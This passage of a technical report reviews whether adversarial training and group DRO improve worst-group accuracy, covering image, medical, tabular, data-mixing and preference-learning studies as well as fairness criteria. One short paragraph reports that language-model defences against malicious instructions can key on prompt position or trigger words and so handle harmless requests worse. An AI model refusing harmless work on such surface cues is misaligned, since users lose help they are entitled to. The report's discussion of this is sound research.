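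If the minority is only 5% of the data, the spurious feature's average signal is 1.35, and the same attack cuts it to 0.85. That is a 37% loss, while the core feature still loses half its signal. The weight t rises from 0.93 to 1.82, and minority accuracy falls from 39% to 20%. Majority accuracy stays at about 96%, so average accuracy barely changes.

The table adds a case in which the core feature is the one that separates the classes better, and the results of an ℓ2 attack. Following Wang and colleagues, the ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large, or 0.71, to make the overall size of the changes equal. The figures are minority accuracies on clean test data, in percent:

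| Minority share | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Clean training | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1.5 | 75 | 81 | 39 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.5 | 39 | 20 | 19 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1 | 82 | 86 | 78 |

The ℓ2 attack lowers minority accuracy in all three cases. It changes each feature in proportion to the weight the first classifier gives it. In the first case, it reduces the core feature's signal by 0.69 and the spurious feature's by only 0.14, so the second classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

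The two-stage method exaggerates this effect, because in real adversarial training the attack would shift to the spurious feature as the model came to rely on it. Recalculating the ℓ2 attack for each new classifier gives minority accuracies of 63%, 26% and 80%, still below those for clean training. The ℓ∞ results stay the same, because that attack depends only on the signs of the weights.

These attacks are large so that the differences are easy to see. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 in their calculations, and the effects at that size are much smaller. They also ran ordinary adversarial training and found the same pattern, but all their experiments used synthetic data with two features. In photographs, it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes. The Waterbirds training data are strongly biased, so the theory predicts a gain from ℓ∞ training only if the birds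 are easier to tell apart than the backgrounds.

### Adding group DRO

Adversarial training changes the inputs, and group DRO changes the group weights, so one training run can do both. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, minimise the worst group's loss under attack. Their algorithm follows group DRO but calculates the loss on attacked images. A group's weight also multiplies the attacker's step size, so groups with higher weights face stronger attacks.

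They trained ResNet-50 networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10. They chose when to stop training by worst-group performance on validation data. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Waterbirds, clean | CelebA, clean | CelebA, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 70.5 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.2 | 73.0 | 37.7 |
| Group DRO | 86.2 | 86.6 | 5.5 |
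| Both | 89.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 |

Adversarial training alone raised clean worst-group accuracy by about two points on each dataset, compared with 13 to 16 points for group DRO. Someone who does not expect attacks therefore has little reason to use adversarial training to help a minority. On CelebA, combining the two methods did no better than group DRO on clean images, but did far better than either method alone under attack. This makes the combination attractive when a model has to be accurate for a minority and withstand attacks.

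The combination's three-point gain on clean Waterbirds images may be due to chance. Chiu and Ma report two sets of results for CIFAR-10, with each class as a group, and ERM's worst-class accuracy was 87.2% in one set and 66.1% in the other. The sets differ in the strength of the attacks, but ERM does not use attacks in training, so the results seem to vary a lot between runs. For Waterbirds under attack, the combined method's reported worst-group accuracy (64.5%) is also higher than its average accuracy (33.6%), which is impossible for a single model on a single test set.

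### Other tests on images and text

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested ordinary adversarial training on NICO, a set of photographs in which the setting is a spurious feature. Accuracy in new settings was 70.5%, compared with 72.1% for ERM. On handwritten digits with colour as the spurious feature, accuracy was 57.9% with adversarial training and 58.5% with ERM. Both differences are small, but neither suggests that adversarial training reduces reliance on misleading cues.

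Xin and colleagues' own method calculates one change for all images from the same source, instead of one for each image. Photographs taken on grass, for example, have similar backgrounds but different objects, so a shared change should mostly disturb the background. Accuracy rose to 68.4% on the coloured digits. On NICO it was 72.6%, within the margin of error of ERM's. The method requires knowing which source each image comes from. Xin and colleagues measured average accuracy in the new settings, not worst-group accuracy.

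In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to place real ImageNet objects in new backgrounds without altering the objects. Adversarially trained ResNets did worse than standard ones on ordinary new backgrounds, but better on backgrounds designed to mislead a classifier.

Adversarial training helped more on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained models on test data from a different distribution than the training data. Adversarial training raised accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OctMNIST, but did not help on PneumoniaMNIST. The paper attributes the standard models' failures to patterns that small attacks can alter. Adversarial training discourages models from using such patterns, but a small attack cannot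 remove a feature as large as a lake behind a bird. The study did not measure accuracy for minority subgroups.

The way training uses altered images also matters. Unlike adversarial training, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained models entirely on images altered to change another model's prediction. The models relied heavily on backgrounds when the alterations were ordinary adversarial changes, but relied more on the bird when the changes had to look plausible. Training on the plausible changes gave 12% higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than standard training.

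There is less evidence for text. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so researchers usually alter the numbers that represent it inside the model. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) combined such attacks with DRO for a task that requires judging an argument's logic separately from its content. This scored 57.53 on the competition's ranking measure. Replacing the attacks with a penalty on inconsistent predictions gave the same score with less compute, so the team used the penalty for its larger model.

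Training language models to resist malicious instructions can also introduce new shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes defences that depend on where a text appears in the prompt or on particular trigger words, rather than on the text's meaning. Models could then handle harmless requests worse when they share these features, much as image classifiers do worse on waterbirds pictured on land.

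## Do the gains appear outside the standard test datasets?

Outside the standard datasets, robust training often does no better for the worst-off group than well-tuned standard training. Large comparisons on patient records, tabular data and photographs found small or inconsistent gains, and some methods made results worse. For language models, group DRO has worked better for choosing the mix of training text than for training the model itself, and even that benefit varies between datasets.

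### What the standard datasets have in common

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each have one strong spurious feature that researchers have labelled, and a good alternative to it. For example, every Waterbirds image shows the bird, so a network can learn to rely on the bird instead of the background.

Other data may offer no such alternative. If some labels are wrong, putting extra weight on high losses can do harm. The data may also lack information that matters for one group. For example, a hospital has little medical history for patients who get most of their care elsewhere, and reweighting its records cannot supply what is missing. Even with complete records, outcomes can be harder to predict for one group. Group DRO raises a group's weight whenever its loss is high, whether or not any model could lower that loss.

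### Patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested robust training on five medical prediction tasks. Three used records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two predicted death in hospital from intensive-care records of 21,139 and 30,680 patients. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

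They compared ERM on all patients with four alternatives: a separate model for each group, equal sampling of groups, choosing settings by the worst group's results, and five versions of group DRO. ERM performed clearly better for some groups than others. When predicting deaths in the Stanford data, its AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. By age, it ranged from 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients to 0.89 for those aged 30 to 44.

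On this task, no alternative clearly raised the AUC of the worst-off group. Calibration, which measures how closely predicted risks match actual rates, improved for a few groups. Equal sampling cut the average calibration error for Black patients from about 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points, and group DRO cut it by a similar amount for patients aged 75 and over. On the readmission task, no alternative improved on ERM. On the two intensive-care tasks, ERM was best overall and for every group, including the worst-off. For long stays, the gains were in overall calibration.

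When the groups were ages, group DRO often made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. Differences in death rates may help explain this. If a model knows only that a share p of a group dies, its average loss on that group is:

−p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

About 4.1% of patients aged 75 and over died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient would therefore give a loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one, so plain group DRO would favour the oldest patients because more of them die. Of the five versions, the one that subtracts this baseline loss from each group's loss before comparing the groups did the least damage, and the one that set the weights by AUC did the most.

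The separate models also indicate how much DRO could achieve, as Słowik and Bottou pointed out. In these experiments, the separate models mostly did no better than a model trained with ERM on all patients, so there was little sign that the majority's influence was worsening predictions for the other groups. This test is weaker for small groups, such as the 8,189 Black patients, because a separate model has much less data to learn from.

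Pfohl and colleagues did not fully tune group DRO. They tuned when to stop training, but took the network's size, learning rate and one form of regularisation from the best ERM model. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO had needed far stronger regularisation than ERM. The results for small groups are also imprecise, so the study could have missed modest gains. For groups that need better predictions, the researchers recommend collecting more data, or new kinds of information that make the outcome easier to predict.

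### Tabular data and decision trees

On tabular data, the type of model can matter more than robust training. Gardner and colleagues compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and US census data on income and public health insurance. They split each dataset into four groups by two traits, such as race and sex. They tried more than 340,000 configurations, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the results.

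Seven of the 17 models were neural networks with some form of robust training, including group DRO, CVaR and DORO. Three more used fairness methods. Four were based on decision trees, which split the data by simple rules such as whether a person is over 40. XGBoost and similar methods combine many trees and train on average loss without treating groups differently.

The tree-based models matched or beat the others on worst-group accuracy on almost every dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than group DRO and chi-squared DRO, both overall and for the worst group. Only DORO on Adult and a fairness method on a crime dataset had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees, and neither difference was statistically significant.

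Trees also needed far less computing time. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a single processor, or about seven seconds each. The 3,250 configurations of chi-squared DRO took 58 days of GPU time, or about 26 minutes each.

Worst-group accuracy also fell sharply for two of the robust models, group DRO and chi-squared DRO, when Gardner and colleagues chose among models by CVaR instead of accuracy. It hardly fell at all for XGBoost. A low CVaR does not guarantee accurate predictions. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives the true answer a probability of only 10% in the remaining cases has a CVaR at 10% of 2.3. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% for everyone is no better than tossing a coin, yet its CVaR is only 0.69.

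The robust methods need a model that training can adjust in small steps, so they do not work with the usual ways of building trees. The comparison therefore cannot show whether robust training would help a tree-based model. The trees probably do better on small groups because they are highly accurate on tabular data in general, though the study did not establish the cause.

### When the groups miss the cause

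Both studies grouped people by demographic traits. The chest X-ray example from Alloula and colleagues showed that such groups are of little use in training when something else, such as medical equipment in the images, causes the errors.

The proportions in the training data explain why. In the researchers' recreations of the problem, the equipment, or a stand-in for it, matched the label in 95% of examples from one sex and 80% from the other. The mismatched examples could teach a model to ignore the equipment, but they make up between 5% and 20% of the weighted data however training weights the sexes. If training gives equal weight to each combination of label and equipment, they make up half.

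Alloula and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating how close each choice of groups could bring the training data to a perfectly balanced set. Across 15 ways of grouping the data, the choices that came closest generally gave the best results, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 depending on the dataset and method. Using randomly chosen groups usually gave worse results than no intervention. Splitting useful groups more finely made little difference.

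Grouping patients by the cause of the errors helped even when many of the group labels were wrong. With up to 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy barely fell. With half of them scrambled, accuracy for the worse-off sex averaged 74.1%, still above ERM's 70.5%. Rough information about the cause was therefore more useful than exact information about an unrelated trait. But the researchers had built the cause into the data. A hospital that finds an accuracy gap between men and women usually has to discover the cause first, and it may not have recorded details such as pacemakers or chest drains.

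### Medical images and faces

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compares 13 methods on seven image datasets, including a standard one and more realistic ones. Two of the seven contain images of skin conditions. The paper tunes each method separately on each dataset. The table gives the worse-off group's accuracy in percent, or AUC times 100 for the two skin datasets, averaged over five runs.

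| Dataset and task | Groups | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Random image changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, wavy hair | Sex | 83.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| UTKFace, sex | Race | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| FairFace, ethnicity | Sex | 66.3 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 67.7 |
| Facet, visible face | Sex | 64.3 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000, skin cancer | Age | 84.7 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 84.7 |
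| Fitz17k, skin cancer | Skin type | 88.4 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 84.5 |

Group DRO beat ERM on two of the seven datasets, and only the gain on Fitz17k exceeded one point. Last-layer retraining gained five points on Waterbirds but at most 0.2 on any other dataset, and its score fell on four. Tan and colleagues conclude that misleading backgrounds may be easier to correct than real differences between demographic groups, and that results on Waterbirds can make a method look more effective than it is.

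The last column gives results for a simple method that ignores groups. It randomly alters training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the model sees more variety. It matched or beat ERM on all seven datasets, although the largest gain was under two points.

ERM is a stronger competitor here than in many studies because Tan and colleagues used group labels in validation, though not in training, to choose its settings by how well it did on both groups. The Waterbirds figures are also higher than in earlier comparisons because the images are grouped only by background. Waterbirds on land share a group with landbirds on land, so errors on them lower the group's accuracy less.

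Results on chest X-rays are similar. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches on 15 diagnostic findings, including balanced sampling and altering images to hide a patient's age or sex. The approaches did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied across groups. Training on the original images was among the best approaches for the worst group's AUC, and one of the image-altering methods was clearly the worst. Trying to equalise groups can also do harm in medicine. *OxEnsemble* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods that reduced gaps between groups lowered performance for all of them, and it recommends setting a minimum performance level for the worst group instead.

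### Choosing the text that language models learn from

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This pretraining data comes from several domains, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers, and developers must decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make this decision, with domains as the groups:

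1. Train a small reference model in the standard way on a starting mix.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, and record the weight of each domain at every step.
3. Average these weights, and use them as the shares of each domain in the training data of a large model.

The second step compares the domains by their excess loss, which is the amount by which the proxy's loss exceeds the reference model's:

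minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x) − ℓ_ref(x)]

Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.1 on chat logs and 1.5 on legal texts, and the reference model has losses of 3.0 and 1.2. Ordinary group DRO would give more weight to chat logs because they are harder to predict. DoReMi would give more weight to legal texts, because the proxy's loss is further above the reference loss there, so it has more left to learn. The reference loss plays the same role as the constants that Słowik and Bottou proposed subtracting from each group's loss.

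Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a collection with 22 domains. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose the mix and then trained a model with 8 billion. The new mix lowered the loss on every domain compared with the default mix. The worst domain's loss fell from 1.71 to 1.46 and the average from 1.64 to 1.40. Accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 points on average. Choosing the mix took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

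The new mix raised the share of some large domains as well as some small ones. General web pages rose from 11% of the data to 61% and philosophy papers from 0.3% to 2.7%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and very hard domains need few examples, and that training on varied text helps with the rest.

In this case, group DRO was useful for finding domain weights, even though the proxy model it trained was poor. With one billion parameters, the proxy did worse than a standard model of the same size on all 22 domains, and its worst-domain loss was 2.11 compared with 1.94. But an ordinary model of that size trained on the proxy's mix of domains beat the standard model on 19 of them. The researchers suspect that multiplying losses by weights, as the proxy's training does, works less well at this size than drawing more text from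 the chosen domains.

The benefits were smaller and less reliable in later tests. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains and measured perplexity, which rises exponentially with the loss. Compared with equal shares of each domain, DoReMi lowered average perplexity in three cases, by at most 0.4 points, and raised it in the other three, by as much as 6.9 points (from 41.6 to 48.5). DoReMi sets each domain's weight by that domain's own excess loss, so it doesn't account for how training on one domain affects the others. A method that estimated these effects during training achieved lower perplexity than equal shares in all six cases, by 0.27 points on average.

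*DataFlex* (2026) tested DoReMi on models with 1.5 billion parameters and two amounts of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The losses on each domain were:

| Domain | Natural share | 6 billion tokens, natural mix | 6 billion tokens, DoReMi | 30 billion tokens, natural mix | 30 billion tokens, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web) | 54.1% | 4.28 | 4.11 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
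| C4 (web) | 28.7% | 4.53 | 4.36 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| GitHub (code) | 4.2% | 2.64 | 3.42 | 3.16 | 2.97 |
| Books | 3.7% | 4.78 | 4.66 | 5.33 | 5.21 |
| ArXiv (science) | 3.4% | 3.51 | 3.41 | 4.54 | 4.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3.1% | 3.55 | 4.00 | 3.22 | 2.99 |
| StackExchange (questions) | 2.8% | 3.40 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 2.71 |

With the smaller amount of text, DoReMi helped the two largest domains but harmed three of the five small ones, including GitHub, whose loss rose by 0.78. With the larger amount, all five small domains improved. Books had the highest loss throughout, and DoReMi lowered it with both amounts of text. A method can therefore help the worst-off domain while harming other small ones.

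Whatever success the method has seems to depend on the reference model. *ProMix* (2026), which applies the same idea to training data for robots, tested a version without one. Average success fell by 3.8% and success in the worst domain by 14.3%, because training put too much weight on the domains with the highest losses, which were typically the noisiest. But *Chameleon* (2025) points out that a reference model also requires extra computation and that its quality affects the result. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that the weights can swing widely during training, so finding a stable mix may require processing much of the data.

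None of these experiments measured results for minority groups of people. Xie and colleagues suggest that better performance on every domain could help such groups. But a domain like Wikipedia or GitHub contains text by and about many kinds of people, so a model could have a lower loss on every domain and still be bad at, say, an uncommon dialect.

### Learning from people who disagree

After pretraining a language model, developers often have people compare two answers to the same prompt, then train the model to be more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. If most of the comparisons come from one group, the training mostly reflects that group's preferences.

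Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied group DRO to this stage. The loss for each comparison is:

ℓ = −ln σ( β × [ change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the other ] )

The changes are relative to the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when training has made the preferred answer relatively more likely.

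The method also adds a description of the group to the prompt, which can matter as much as the group weights. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to a prompt and 10% prefer answer B. Without group information, σ(…) is the same predicted probability of preferring A for everyone. Average training sets it to 0.9, which gives the majority a loss of 0.11 and the minority a loss of 2.3. Group DRO sets it to 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69 and the two answers equal probability. If the prompt identifies the group, the model can learn to give each group the answer it prefers.

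Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences between groups on a dataset of opinions from around the world. They warn that focusing on the worst-off group may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they offer a compromise between the two goals.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from a proof that a single reward model, which scores answers by how much people should like them, cannot represent sufficiently different preferences. It therefore uses several reward models and trains the language model to raise the lowest of their scores:

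maximise over π: min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β × (distance from the original model)

Here π is the language model, and r_g is the score that group g's reward model gives to answer y for prompt x. The tests used GPT-2 and a model with 7 billion parameters, both small by 2026 standards. *MPO* (2025) describes notable practical limitations of the approach and proposes combining models after training instead.

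Unlike DoReMi, neither of these objectives subtracts a baseline, so a group whose members disagree among themselves could keep receiving extra weight no matter what the model learns.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

Larger models usually do better for the worst-off group, but they do not reliably narrow the gap. For example, as the standard models in the DoReMi experiments grew from 280 million to 8 billion parameters, their loss on the worst domain fell from 2.39 to 1.71, far more than DoReMi improved it at any size. The average loss fell just as much, so the worst domain's loss stayed 0.07 above it throughout.

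Tan and colleagues also tested models that take both images and text, without training them on the datasets. The table compares the smallest and largest models from four families released in 2024 and 2025, using their average results on the five non-medical datasets.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 → 34 | 66.1 → 66.9 | 3.9 → 7.3 |
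| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 → 72 | 75.7 → 76.3 | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 → 27 | 61.6 → 74.4 | 10.5 → 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 → 90 | 69.3 → 70.5 | 10.1 → 11.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every family, but only Gemma 3 gained more than two points, and the gap widened in the other three families. Family mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen model was more accurate for the worst group than the largest LLaVA or Llama 3.2 model. Even within a family, larger models were not always better, since a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was less accurate for the worst group than the one with 7 billion.

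Much smaller image models, trained with ERM on each dataset, averaged 78.1% for the worst group, better than any model in the table. But the largest Qwen model reached 91.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.2% for ERM and 89.5% for the best of the 13 specialised methods. Broad pretraining seems to help a lot when the background is misleading, but less with tasks such as judging whether someone's hair is wavy, where the same model scored 66.0% for the sex it judged less accurately. Newer models may do better, but a high average score alone would not be enough to establish that.

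### When to expect a gain

Robust training is most likely to help when a better model for the worst-off group exists and the training groups separate the examples needed to learn it. Waterbirds meets both conditions if the groups combine label and background. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, a better model existed, but training with groups based on sex could not find it. In the patient records, it is doubtful that a better model for the worst-off patients could be learned from the available data.

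Before trying group DRO, developers can train a separate model on the minority, as Słowik and Bottou recommend. If it cuts the minority's loss from 0.9 to 0.3, most of the loss is avoidable. If it reaches only 0.85, the cause could be noise, missing information or a shortage of examples. To check for a shortage, developers can train on half of the minority's data and then on all of it. If the loss on new examples is lower with all the data, collecting more would probably help. If it is about the same, the group probably needs better labels or new kinds of information, which reweighting cannot provide.

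## Does higher worst-group accuracy make a model fairer?

Higher worst-group accuracy makes a model fairer by one definition of fairness, which is based only on how well the model serves its worst-served group. Other definitions compare how often groups receive a positive prediction, such as an approved loan, and a model can fail these even if it is equally accurate for every group. In a November 2026 study of income records, adversarial training hardly changed the gap in positive predictions between men and women. A constraint halved the gap, mainly by reducing positive predictions for men.

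### Four fairness criteria

In the table, Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true label, and A is the group. A value of 1 means a positive label or prediction.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All groups have the same P(Ŷ = 1 given A) |
| Equal opportunity | All groups have the same true-positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1 and A) |
| Equalised odds | All groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0 and A) |
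| Minimax fairness | The highest error rate of any group is as low as possible |

Higher worst-group accuracy makes a model fairer by the minimax criterion, which judges a model by its highest group error rate. Group DRO instead minimizes the highest group loss. A low worst-group loss does not imply that a model meets other fairness criteria, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*.

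Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay. A model that predicts this perfectly has a worst-group accuracy of 100% and satisfies equalised odds, but it approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity's requirement of equal approval rates. If the model instead approves 40 people in each group, it must turn down at least 20 people in group A who would repay and approve at least 20 in group B who would not. Worst-group accuracy is then at most 80%, and any other equal approval rate would lower that limit.

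Equal accuracy can also hide opposite errors. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients, half of them ill. A model misses ten ill patients in the first group and wrongly flags ten healthy ones in the second. It is 90% accurate for both groups, but its true-positive rates are 80% and 100%. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) notes that one group may then receive too little treatment and the other too much.

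Worst-group accuracy is more closely linked to equalised odds when the groups combine label and attribute, as they do in Waterbirds and CelebA. If a model is at least 90% accurate for every combination, all true-positive rates lie between 90% and 100% and all false-positive rates between 0% and 10%, so neither rate can differ by more than ten points between attribute groups. Accuracy for a whole demographic group guarantees much less. In the Adult dataset, about 11% of women have a high income, so a model that predicts a low income for every woman is about 89% accurate for women but identifies none of the high earners.

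### Helping the worst-off group

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, argue that minimising the highest group error rate is better than making all groups' error rates equal. If a model has a 38% error rate for every group, the minimax model has an error rate of at most 38% for every group, so no group does worse and some may do better.

On the COMPAS training data, their minimax model's group errors ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. On the same data, an algorithm designed to equalise error rates gave every group an error of 38% to 39%. That algorithm may exaggerate the difference, because adding errors for the better-served groups would in principle have equalised the rates at about 32.5%. On a dataset of bicycle rentals grouped by season, equalising the errors increased them for autumn and winter without reducing them for the other seasons.

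The minimax goal makes little sense for one type of error alone, because a model that never predicts reoffending has no false positives for any group. Diana and colleagues therefore cap each group's false-positive rate and minimise the overall error under that cap. Without a cap, the highest false-positive rate on COMPAS was about 37%. With a cap of 5%, the overall error was 39%, and with a cap of zero it rose to 44%.

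With more than two groups, many models can have the same worst-group error but different errors on the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes taking the models with the lowest worst-group error, choosing among them by the lowest second-highest group error, and so on for the remaining groups.

Hashimoto and colleagues justify helping the worst-off group with John Rawls's theory of justice, treating accuracy as a resource to distribute among groups. Rawls's difference principle favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls argued that this arrangement is also stable, because minorities have reason to consent to it and maintain it. The parallel in machine learning is a minority that keeps using a service because it works for them.

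Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their argument inherits the objections to Rawls, and name three critiques from the 1970s. Altham objected that the worst-off group is an abstraction that need not be a real demographic group. In the hospital records that Pfohl and colleagues studied, the standard model predicted deaths less well for men than for women, so a worst-case method would favour men. Yet women may be worse off in medicine in other ways, and Mittelstadt and colleagues cite evidence that doctors disproportionately misdiagnose heart disease in women.

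Mueller and colleagues objected that the principle is extremely averse to risk. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.10 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, and another has a loss of 0.49 for both. Under the minimax rule, the second model is better, even though it makes the majority much worse off and the minority only slightly better off.

Harsanyi proposed utilitarianism with diminishing returns, which adds up everyone's welfare but assumes that a given benefit matters more to people who have less. A simple version for machine learning averages the squares of the losses. If the majority makes up 90% of the data, this average is 0.034 for the first of the two models above and 0.240 for the second, so minimizing it avoids the extreme choice. In the report's running example, the average is 0.090 for the model that ERM selects and 0.045 for the one that is better for the minority. Minimizing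 it therefore helps the minority when this is possible without raising the majority's loss too much. Tilted training with a positive tilt works in a similar way.

Two other theories of justice are prioritarianism, which gives extra moral weight to benefits for worse-off people, and sufficientarianism, which holds that everyone should reach an adequate minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues take no position on which theory is right.

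### Closing a gap by making a group worse off

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for cases where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and that loss helps no one else.

Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The developer can raise the 60 to 70 by flagging more borderline cases among Black patients, but this also causes more false alarms. If further false alarms are unacceptable, the developer can still close the remaining gap by removing the flag from ten white patients who will develop cancer. The true-positive rates are then equal, but the system misses ten more cancers and finds no additional ones among Black patients.

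This happens because most fairness criteria require equality without specifying a level. A model satisfies demographic parity if it approves everyone, no one, or any equal share of each group. Developers usually choose the most accurate of these options. Accuracy falls least when they change the predictions the model is least sure about, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to raise the lower approval rate partway and reduce the higher one to meet it.

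Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on the Adult dataset, using deeper decision trees than the default. They enforced demographic parity, equal true-positive rates and equal true-negative rates in turn. Each time, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's rate fell. They acknowledge that these drops alone do not prove levelling down, since some may have been necessary for the other group's gain. They also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true-positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. Readers cannot see such losses when a study reports only the gap.

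Philosophers have long disputed whether equality can justify levelling down, which means making some people worse off without making anyone better off. For a strict egalitarian, who values only equality, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect, because nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Critics reply that a change can hardly be good if it benefits no one. Most egalitarians avoid the problem by valuing welfare as well as equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can itself insult the disadvantaged group. For example, after a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, which showed that it would rather everyone lose the pools than share them.

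Levelling down can still have a purpose. When Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Taking an advantage away can also be necessary when a resource is scarce, such as a college's budget for men's and women's sports. Accuracy is usually not scarce, because finding cancer in one patient does not stop the system from finding it in another. But *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that limited resources can make some losses unavoidable. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, each extra scan for one group leaves one fewer for the other.

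Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that minimum-based criteria can also level down if they compare groups. For example, a rule that the same share of each group must reach the minimum can be met by lowering that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, so the better-off group cannot fall below its own baseline.

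Minimax training does not reward levelling down, because raising a better-served group's loss cannot lower the highest loss.

### Robustness and parity on income records

The November 2026 study by Rivas and Frank shows how robustness, parity and opportunity can change independently. They used logistic regression and a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on 45,222 records from the Adult dataset. The models did not use sex as an input. Attacks could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but not categories such as occupation.

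The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for logistic regression and from 62.8% to 74.2% for the network.

Attacks also widened the parity gap, the difference between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to have a high income. With standard training, the strongest attack widened the gap by 4.91 points for logistic regression and 5.58 for the network. With adversarial training, it widened the gap by only 0.70 and 0.58 points, reductions of 85.7% and 89.5%. On clean inputs, however, adversarial training hardly changed the gap, which fell from 18.95 to 18.48 points for logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 for the network.

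Rivas and Frank then added a parity budget τ to adversarial training:

(men's average predicted probability − women's average predicted probability)² ≤ τ

The probabilities come from attacked training examples. At τ = 0.015, the two averages can differ by at most 0.12. The budget limits probabilities rather than final predictions, so it does not guarantee a particular parity gap.

The table gives results on clean inputs, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is in percent and the gaps are in percentage points. The opportunity gap is the men's true-positive rate minus the women's, so a negative gap means the model correctly identifies a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men.

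| Training | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Logistic: parity gap | Logistic: opportunity gap | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: parity gap | Network: opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 78.3 | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial | 74.0 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 77.5 | 18.3 | 8.7 |
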